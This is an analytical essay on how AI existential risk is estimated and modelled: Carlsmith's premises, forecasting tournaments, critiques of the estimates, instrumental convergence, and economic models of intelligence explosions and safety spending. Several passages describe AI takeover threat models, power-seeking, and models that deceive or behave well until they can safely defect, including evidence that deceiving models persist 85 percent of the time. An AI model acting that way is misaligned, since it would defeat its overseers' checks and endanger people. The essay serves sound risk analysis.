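Yudkowsky named the *multiple-stage fallacy*, the mistake of breaking an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying these to get a misleadingly low probability for the event. This happens partly because people do not revise their estimate for each step enough when they assume the earlier steps have happened.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are six premises, and each has a probability of either 20 or 90 percent, with an even chance of each. The average is 55 percent. If the six are unrelated, the chance that all of them hold is 0.55⁶, or about 2.8 percent. Now suppose that a single unknown fact, such as how hard AI is to control, makes them all high or all low together. Then the chance is

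$$\tfrac12\,(0.9^6+0.2^6)\approx 27\%$$

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same answer only if the forecaster raises them correctly, to 55, 77, 87, 89, 90 and 90 percent for the successive premises. They have to rise because each premise that holds is evidence that the later ones will too.

The superforecasters may have made this error, since their overall estimate is five times the product of their figures for the six premises. But these are group figures, and multiplying a group's typical answers need not give the typical product of its members' answers. Kokotajlo's answers are a clearer case because they come from one person, and he also thought the fallacy was a problem. His extra 21 points could also reflect the chance of disasters outside the six premises. Carlsmith agreed that such disasters were possible, and for that reason called estimates based on his premises lower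 bounds.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who put the risk above 77 percent, objected that the list should give the conditions for survival, all of which must be met, rather than the conditions for disaster. If survival needed five things, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of disaster would be 67 percent. The arithmetic is valid for either list, and the choice between them depends on which outcome someone regards as the default.

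Carlsmith tried to check for the bias by compressing his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. Multiplied together, these again gave about 5 percent, though he conceded that he had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also pointed out that a short list can hide necessary steps.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a prize contest entry, Bates drew the opposite lesson from uncertainty about the stages. His best estimate was about 1.6 percent, and he thought it more likely than not that the true risk was below 3 percent. He relies on a real effect, which also appears in the unrelated version of the example above. The average there is 2.8 percent but the middle case is only 0.6 percent, because a few bad combinations pull the average up. For an event that can happen only once, though, the average is the probability. If a coin toss decides whether the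 risk is 3 or 33 percent, the risk before the toss is 18 percent.

### The tournament

Researchers can also skip the stages and ask people for the final probability. The largest attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts completed the tournament's four stages over four months, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

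The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave more than 12 percent, and a quarter gave less than 0.25 percent. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because extinction is a narrower outcome than humans losing power to AI.

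In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 percent. The participants then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most.

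The forecasting records of superforecasters and domain experts so far give no reason to prefer either group's figure. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall.

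### No reference class, no theory, no record

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, give the most thorough critique of all these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

An insurer justifies a probability by induction, counting accidents among past drivers who resemble the customer. Those drivers are the *reference class*. As reference classes for AI takeover, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these involved building something more capable than its makers and losing control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every event is unique to some degree, but they think AI takeover is far more so than even the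 collapse of the Soviet Union, for which a forecaster could at least look at other states in crisis.

A theory can help estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. Nobody has recorded a civilisation-ending asteroid impact, but astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to how often larger ones occur. They can then use physics to calculate how large an asteroid would have to be for its dust to ruin farming worldwide. There are no such laws for technology and governance. Narayanan and Kapoor note that estimates of how much compute AI will require rely on comparisons with the brain, and that these estimates do not address loss of control anyway.

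That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. But ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 percent. With the logarithmic scoring rule, telling them apart with 95 percent confidence would take about 100 million forecasts.

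That figure is too high for a tournament, because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both alike. Let ε be the 1 percent floor. On each question the better forecaster's expected lead is about ε²/4, and the variance of the lead is also about ε²/4, so the number of questions needed is

$$N\approx 1.645^2\times\frac{4}{\varepsilon^2}\approx 108{,}000$$

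If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1 percent, about 1,000 questions would be enough. That is still far more than the 172 in the 2022 tournament, so the practical conclusion holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. That is a reason to distrust a survey average, but a much weaker reason to distrust an argument such as Carlsmith's, which readers can judge premise by premise. He did admit, though, that most of the people he discussed it with shared his concern.

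The reference-class objection is also weaker when the problem is split into premises. Companies have often released risky products under competitive pressure, and governments have often failed to coordinate, so the second and fourth premises have some relevant precedents. The third and fifth have almost none, and the reviewers' answers differ most on these two.

### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen said on a 2023 podcast that he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world was supposed to end (quoted in a forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*). For Covid and climate change, he said, there were many models, some with data, and people could look at them and decide whether they liked them. The episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) gives his view that people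 worried about AI needed a more convincing case. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) similarly argued that the pessimistic arguments lack the extensive peer-reviewed research that supports climate-change arguments.

Cowen doubts takeover more than he doubts AI's abilities. A Cato Institute podcast lists him as a signatory of a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which comes close to accepting Carlsmith's first premise.

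Taken literally, his demand for a mathematical model had been met two years earlier, when Carlsmith published an estimate that multiplied six probabilities. World2 had 43 variables and ran on a computer, and Nordhaus still called it measurement without data. The Covid and climate models have authority because researchers can test them against records of epidemics and temperatures, and no such record exists for a first takeover. A fuller model could still help by making the links between premises explicit, since in the example of the six premises these links can change the answer tenfold.

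### Do the arguments support the premises?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the reasoning behind the third and fourth premises. Both rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that the same means, such as money or power, are useful for very different ends. He separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- power would help agents with many different goals;
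- many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it;
- many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

The argument depends on the last claim, but he concludes that the leading arguments for that claim do not establish it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things.

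Defenders answer that training may leave an AI system without those other concerns. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. In a real experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such failures come from simple systems or crude instructions. He presented Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and it rejected the plan on moral grounds.

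The reply works against Russell's story, in which the trouble starts when a machine takes an instruction too literally. It does little against Carlsmith's worry that a dangerous system would behave well until it was safe not to. Such a system, if asked about its plans, would give the same answer as a harmless one. Thorstad himself remarks that a system planning this would hardly announce it.

Thorstad is more convincing about the mathematical theorems. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain kind of model, keeping options open is the best choice under most possible goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on and choose among nine others. If its values are shuffled at random among the ten outcomes, shutting down is best only a tenth of the time. Thorstad objects that nobody trains an AI system by shuffling its values. Most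 ways of rearranging his own values would have him rob an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but that doesn't mean he was ever likely to have such values.

He adds a case in which counting outcomes gives an absurd answer. In it, the agent can enter a large dreamland of harmless states but never leave. Since the dreamland has more outcomes than anything else, most shuffled goals favour entering it, so building it would end the danger. If a sensible agent would see through this, then counting outcomes does not predict what agents do. Solow had said that World3's collapse was closer to an assumption than a conclusion, and the same is true of a theorem that derives power-seeking from randomly drawn goals.

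These arguments weaken the support for the premises but give no evidence that they are false, so they justify a figure lower than Carlsmith's more easily than they justify Thorstad's 0.1 percent. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad also objects to people who assign a strong claim a probability of, say, 1 percent and then rely on the size of the stakes to make their case.

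### Which premises leave evidence

People can check some of the six premises before any catastrophe. The first is the easiest to check because researchers already measure what AI systems can do. The growth in METR's time horizons is a good reason to raise that premise's probability. Raising it from 65 to 95 percent would bring Carlsmith's total to 7.5 percent.

To assess the third premise, researchers need evidence about how AI systems behave when their objectives and instructions conflict. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) broke Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims, one of which is that some systems will detect whether they are in training or in use. Developers can test for this ability, which matters because a system that has it could pass every test and still misbehave in use.

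In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviews how little such results establish. Lohn cites evidence that AI models that had begun to deceive continued to do so 85 percent of the time, and a study in which models recommended tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The first result supports the third premise and weakens Thorstad's suggestion that misbehaviour is a feature of simple systems, but it does not show how often a model starts to deceive when nobody is testing it. The second is better evidence of bad advice than of power-seeking. The simulations resembled the rivalry between two superpowers around 1960, and, as Lohn says, nobody knows how far leaders would defer to a machine.

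Incidents outside the laboratory bear mostly on the fourth premise, and their effect on the total is unclear. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, that would show that developers deploy or test systems they cannot fully control. But if it did $10 million of damage, Carlsmith's threshold would still be 100,000 times higher. He also expected such accidents to serve as warnings, which was a main reason he put the fourth premise at 65 percent rather than higher. Whether an incident should raise or lower that figure depends on how developers and governments react to it.

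The fifth premise is the hardest to test, since the only direct evidence would be the disaster itself. The sixth is partly a question of values, which no experiment can settle. Evidence for the early premises can therefore accumulate for years while the overall probability still depends on a judgement about the fifth, just as the years in which World3 projected growth didn't settle whether collapse would follow.

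### One number, three numbers or none

Carlsmith gave figures because he thought a phrase such as "significant risk" would leave his meaning unclear. He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. He also argued that people who care about the future bet on it through their actions, whether or not they write down a forecast. For example, a government that lets AI development go ahead has in effect judged the danger small enough to accept.

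Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgement about probabilities. They decline to give a probability of catastrophe, but they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty can support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger point is that a government owes the public reasons for costly rules, and that a guessed probability does not count as one.

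Lohn proposes a way to state a judgement that also shows how little evidence supports it. If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. The evidence guarantees only 1/6, which Lohn calls the *belief* in a star, and allows as much as 4/6, which he calls the *plausibility*. He would have experts give three figures that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance.

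A single probability leaves out the third figure, the weight given to not knowing. Someone who says 25 percent could mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The first two figures have the same ratio in both cases, but the first person claims to know a great deal and the second almost nothing. Carlsmith gives a range of 1 to 40 percent around his 5 percent, so his answer is closer to the second kind than the 5 percent alone suggests.

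In the 2022 tournament, Lohn's method would have distinguished people who had seen reasons to think AI safe from people who had seen no reason to think it dangerous. A median combines the two groups. But the method doesn't supply new evidence, because experts would have to judge its three figures as they now judge one. It also doesn't show how to act when belief is near zero and plausibility is near one.

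## What does substitution do in economic models of AI?

Carlsmith's first two premises, that people can build very capable AI at an affordable cost and have strong incentives to do so, are partly economic. Economists' models of such questions depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Solow used it to argue that a world running short of ore need not collapse. In models of AI, the scarce input is people, and growth speeds up if machines can easily replace them.

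Suppose that output Y combines machines K and people L with equal weights, and that the number of people stays at 1. For any elasticity σ except one,

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

| Machines | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
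| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in machines roughly doubles output, and adding more machines can never raise it above twice its starting level. With an elasticity of 2, the same increase in machines raises output thirtyfold.

An elasticity of substitution below one puts a ceiling on output in both Solow's models and models of AI. In Solow's models the ceiling falls as ore runs out, so a high elasticity is good news. In AI models the ceiling limits how much machines can increase output, so people who fear that powerful systems will arrive before anyone can control them should hope for a low elasticity, especially in AI research.

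But automation can raise the ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling equals one divided by the weight of people in production, so cutting that weight from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the ceiling from 2 to 10. A low elasticity slows growth only while some essential work still needs people, so how fast that work is automated matters as much as the elasticity.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

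More than forty years after he attacked World2, Nordhaus examined the opposite kind of forecast in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). Some computer scientists expected AI to make economic growth accelerate without limit, which they called the Singularity. Nordhaus dated it, for practical purposes, to the year when growth passes 20 percent.

He first asked whether consumers might bring it about by spending more and more on goods that were rapidly getting cheaper. In American data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, spending instead shifted slightly away from such goods. Even a strong shift towards them would not have made growth unbounded, so he turned to production.

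In his model, people save a share s of output and invest it in information capital, such as computers and software. The productivity of that capital grows at a steady rate h. If the elasticity is above one, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, and the growth rate of output approaches

$$g_Y = h + s\,\frac{Y}{K}$$

Output per unit of capital, Y/K, grows at the rate h, so g keeps rising. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes. In a simulation with h at 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeded the range of Nordhaus's chart after about 70 years. Wages also grew explosively, although workers' share of income shrank towards zero.

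Nordhaus then compared the model's predictions with American data.

| Prediction | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | 1.0% a year in 2000–14, well below the 1950s peak | Negative |
| Rising share of income for capital | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
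| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, though the computer equipment part has recently slipped | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad sign of them | Negative |

He concluded that "the Singularity is not near". The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used a partly different set of tests. According to the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, it added the price of capital and the growth of wages, and neither favoured a singularity. One commenter there took the results as real evidence against an early singularity but still gave it a meaningful probability. The thread also includes the objection that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly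 short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about what technological change looks like.

His simulation helps to show which tests are informative. If capital starts with a third of income and its quantity grows by 3 percent a year, an elasticity of 1.25 makes its share rise by about 0.6 points a year at first. The American share has risen nearly that fast since 2000, so the capital-share test cannot distinguish an ordinary economy from the early years of an explosive one. The productivity test can, because productivity in the simulation would already be growing by about 3.3 percent a year, more than three times the rate he measured.

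The tests are therefore good evidence that the United States was not on that path by 2014. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the machines in the data could not do a researcher's job. In Nordhaus's example, an airline that goes from two pilots to one doubles its output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the human input altogether. An elasticity estimated from the first kind of change may not hold for the second.

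### Investment and prices inside GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* is an integrated assessment model, like Nordhaus's DICE, but it models AI instead of the climate. Its first part converts investment into effective compute. The second calculates the share of work tasks that AI can do, which rises with each tenfold increase in effective compute until it reaches 100 percent. The third calculates output, some of which is reinvested in chips and research.

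A *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker, chooses how much to invest to give a typical household the highest lifetime consumption. When the planner expects AI to automate more work, it buys more compute and spends more on hardware and software research. This research lowers the cost of effective compute, which the model calculates at each step. Better software improves every existing chip, while better hardware improves only new ones, and about 30 percent of the stock of chips wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

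Buying chips faster also makes them dearer. Let x be the chips added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, scaled by a parameter for how hard expansion is. The average price, compared with a world without supply problems, is then

$$\frac{(1+x)^{\chi}-1}{\chi x}$$

*GATE* uses values of χ above 2. With χ at 3 and the scaling parameter at 1, replacing the 30 percent of chips that wear out costs a third more than the base price. Buying as many chips as already exist costs 2.3 times the base price per chip, and buying twice as many costs 4.3 times the base price. The planner therefore spreads purchases over time.

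This is the kind of price feedback that Solow found missing from World3. *GATE* also has a physical limit. Computing gives off heat, so usable compute is

$$\tilde Q=\frac{Q}{1+Q/C_L}$$

where Q is the compute installed and C_L is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, based on 1 percent of the solar energy the Earth receives. Extra chips become almost useless near the limit, but nothing collapses. Nordhaus had been relaxed about energy on other grounds, estimating that the energy needed for a computation had fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the first electronic computers. Such a trend helps only while efficiency improves as fast as computing grows, the same condition that World3's critics needed for ore.

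Unlike Cotra's framework, *GATE* also lets developers replace some training compute with test-time compute, which a model uses when it answers. For example, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute might replace a tenfold increase in training compute. This substitution works only over a few orders of magnitude.

Assuming a planner is convenient but generous, because real companies compete, borrow and misjudge demand, and Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. Epoch AI offers one optional setting in which investors are more cautious because they are uncertain how much compute automation needs, and another in which they undervalue research. The model assumes a fixed list of tasks, so automation never creates new kinds of work for people.

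*GATE* uses data to set today's share of automated tasks, so that simulated spending on compute matches actual spending. The compute needed to automate everything and the point where substantial automation begins are judgements. Users choose the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work, so the model can show what follows from a low or a high elasticity, but not which is right. It has no counterpart to the damage function in DICE, so more capable AI in *GATE* only ever makes people richer.

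### Can researchers' work replace compute?

The elasticity that matters most for the arrival of powerful AI is the one between research labour and compute inside AI companies. With unlimited research labour from AI and a fixed amount of compute, progress might accelerate dramatically if labour could substitute for compute, or stall if research still had to wait for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion would take when software is the only thing that improves. In their model,

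$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{\phi}F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

where A is the quality of algorithms, θ a constant, K research compute and L research labour, which includes AI researchers. As A improves, the same chips can run more of them. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress, and λ measures how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. The table also uses γ, the weight of compute in research.

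| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for an explosion | With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | φ > 1 | 0.5, no explosion |
| One | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.85, no explosion |
| Above one | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, explosion |

The numbers in the last column are invented, but they show that changing the elasticity alone can change the outcome. When the elasticity is below one, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could set it off. Whitfill and Wu thought this condition fairly implausible.

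Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes. But training runs were growing too, and researchers may need to test ideas at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing raw compute with the number of near-full-size experiments a company can run. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

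So the answer depends on which version one believes, and neither estimate is strong. Both rest on 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first version gave 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line. The second version has a deeper problem, because they had no figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data cannot show how companies change that number when the price changes. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent.

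The AI Futures Project assumed an elasticity of substitution slightly below one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses an elasticity below one, treating research tasks as complements. But it holds physical compute fixed and explicitly leaves out the conditions under which a shortage of compute could stop an intelligence explosion.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. This fits the earlier example, where the ceiling rises as the weight of people falls. It is uncertain whether automation would keep spreading that fast, much as it was uncertain whether technical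 progress would continue as the Sussex reruns assumed.

### How strong is the feedback loop now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoided estimating the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, and called the earlier attempt inconclusive. They asked instead whether AI already improves itself enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration* because, as two of them wrote for METR (2026), the many definitions of "recursive self-improvement" have caused a lot of confusion.

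They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Suppose that a new model scores one point higher. It makes research more productive, the extra research makes algorithms more efficient, and the better algorithms raise the next model's score. Progress sustains itself if the first point leads to more than one further point:

$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{return to research}}\times\underbrace{e}_{\text{gain in research effort per point}}\times\underbrace{6.5}_{\text{points from better algorithms}}>1$$

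They put r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. The condition is then that one point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which comes to about 9 percent a point. Even this is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one part of research. Reaching 15 percent a point would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

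However, the threshold is sensitive to r. Their paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and each gives a different threshold if research inputs still triple every year.

| Algorithms improve per year | Return to research, r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
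| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

If the engineers' fourfold gain were accurate, the last row would mean that the acceleration had already begun. If the true gain were twofold, the upper end of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain per point would be about 4 percent, which is still too small for acceleration. These estimates measure somewhat different things, and research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r. The calculation is good evidence that the loop was weak until recently, but not that it is weak today. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

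They also explain how an acceleration could stop. Suppose that training needs two kinds of algorithm and that its total compute is the sum of what each kind uses. Then 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two kinds. If both start out equal and AI improves only the second, overall efficiency can at most double. This is the elasticity of 0.5 from the first table, applied within a training run. AI might also become excellent at tasks that computers can check, such as speeding up code, without becoming much better at the rest of the economy's work. Nordhaus's productivity test would not detect an acceleration that narrow. In one survey they cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

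### Does the charge of missing prices fit?

Economists complained that World3 had no prices to make people use less of a scarce resource. The nearest equivalent to such a resource in AI forecasts is compute, and the models treat it very differently.

| Model | Supply of compute | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Price falls on a set schedule, then stops falling | Grows on a set schedule up to 1% of the largest economy's output |
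| Davidson (2023) | Developers take a larger share of the world's chips until few are left to take | Jumps once AI can automate about 6% of tasks |
| *GATE* | Faster expansion costs more; heat sets a limit | Follows expected returns |
| Whitfill and Wu | Fixed | None |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Fixed in the basic model | In an extended model, higher output pays for more compute |

The charge partly fits Cotra's forecast. Her ceiling on spending limits purchases somewhat as a price would, but nothing in the forecast makes chips more expensive as demand rises. The charge does not fit *GATE*. Whitfill and Wu deliberately left prices out of their explosion model to see what software could do by itself over a short period. That is a reasonable question, but the answer does not forecast what companies with growing revenue would do. Simple extrapolations of time horizons contain no prices.

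Leaving out prices biased World3 towards collapse. Leaving them out of AI forecasts can bias the results in either direction. A shortage of chips or electricity would raise costs and delay powerful systems, while success would attract investment and bring them forward. Cunningham and colleagues expect both effects, and add that capital may run short and that local opposition has already stopped some American data centres.

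Even a working market for chips would not limit AI risk the way Solow hoped prices would limit the use of copper. Chip prices rise when chips are scarce, whether or not the systems that run on them are dangerous. A developer that increases the chance of an AI takeover pays nothing for the risk it imposes on everyone else, just as the factories in Solow's essay paid nothing for the air they polluted.

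## Do AI risk models leave out how people would respond?

Marie Jahoda of the Sussex group complained that World3 contained no adaptive response. A critic who makes this complaint about an AI risk model may mean that the model contains no response at all, so the danger grows whatever anybody notices. Fixing that requires a new equation. The critic may instead mean that the model's response is too weak or too slow, which requires only changing a number.

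### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out how people would respond, and its members have said so openly since August 2026. Their earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. They later admitted that they had not thought much about whether the dates did, and that some of them had assumed they did not. Every forecast now describes what would happen if AI advanced "as fast as is technically feasible". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, forecasts that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The same post urges developers to pause or slow down.

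These two positions are consistent, because a government can use a date that assumes no action to judge how long it has to act. But the date is not a prediction of what will happen. The same is true of World3's standard run, which assumed no major change of policy.

The AI Futures Project writes about responses separately, in scenarios. *AI 2027* splits into two endings after researchers find signs that the leading company's best system is misaligned. In one the company carries on, and in the other it slows down. Even after a successful correction, power would pass by default to a few dozen technology magnates and US officials, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. It chose the response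 itself, as the *Limits* team did when it stopped growth in the stabilised runs. Such a scenario can show what a response might achieve, but not whether people will respond that way.

Carlsmith's estimate accounts for people's responses, because his fourth and fifth premises allow for people learning from early accidents and correcting the problem in time. The superforecasters who gave the fifth premise a much lower probability in effect judged his assumed response too weak. But a single percentage covers everything governments, companies and engineers might do, so it doesn't show how quickly he expects them to act.

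### Safety spending that depends on the danger

Economists have built models in which the size of the response follows from the size of the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagined a typical person who can consume income or spend part of it on safety. After about ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not. If x is the share of income that goes to safety, the probability of extinction is

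$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

where δ₀ is the risk if people spend nothing, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. People spend until another dollar on safety would be worth no more to them than a dollar of consumption. With yearly income set to 1, this happens when

$$e^{\alpha x} = \alpha\,\varphi\,\delta_0\,V\,(1-x)^2$$

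V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. Jones started from the figure of about $10 million per life that American agencies use, which makes V about 120 after discounting. He set δ₀ at 1 percent and φ at a half, and assumed that spending one year's GDP would remove half the removable risk, so α is about 6.9. Both sides of the equation then equal about 3 when x is 0.158, so the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years.

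| Risk if people spend nothing | Best yearly spending | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Nothing | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | 1.20% |

Spending rises with the danger once the risk exceeds about 0.24 percent, the value found by setting x to zero in the equation. People who thought the risk was lower would spend nothing. Jones also ran ten million simulations with uncertain inputs. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

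Jones calculated how much people should spend, without predicting how much they will. He thinks the world very probably spends too little. Spending 1 percent of American GDP, or nearly $300 billion a year, was worthwhile in about two-thirds of his simulations. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds in 2020, though this leaves out costs such as the income people forgo because of regulation. Jones's best evidence that people can respond on the necessary scale is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, but Covid-19 was already killing people when they responded.

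Accepting the risk can also be rational. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asked how large a one-time chance of extinction people should tolerate in exchange for much faster growth. The answer was 33 percent if extra consumption loses its value slowly as people get richer, and 2 percent or less if it loses its value faster. But if AI also halved death rates by curing cancer and heart disease, people in the second case would accept about 25 percent, because AI would also lower their risk of dying from other causes.

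### A risk that rises and then falls

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, followed the response over centuries. They trace the idea of slowing growth for the sake of survival back at least to *The Limits to Growth*, and argue that it is usually mistaken. Let A be the highest consumption that technology allows, and let x now be the fraction of it that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The yearly probability of a catastrophe is

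$$h = h_0\,A^{a}\,x^{b}, \qquad b>a>0$$

The risk rises with better technology and falls as society gives up consumption for safety. Because b is larger than a, a society that held its consumption fixed and put all further growth into safety would become steadily safer.

A poor society gives up no consumption to reduce risk, because it badly needs that consumption, so its risk rises with technology. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and their future becomes more valuable, so they give up a growing share of their consumption for safety. Risk therefore rises to a peak and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve.

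In their example, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the yearly risk is now 0.1 percent. Risk keeps rising for about 25 years, to roughly 0.16 percent, and in the long run it falls at the rate

$$\frac{(b-a)(\gamma-1)}{b+\gamma-1}\times 2\%$$

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a at 1, b at 2 and γ at 1.5, the rate is 0.4 percent a year. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is about 65 percent. More than nine-tenths of the remaining danger comes after the peak, when people are already responding, because the risk falls so slowly. If γ were 1 or less, the risk would never fall fast enough and a catastrophe would be certain eventually, although people would still be spending the amount that suited them best.

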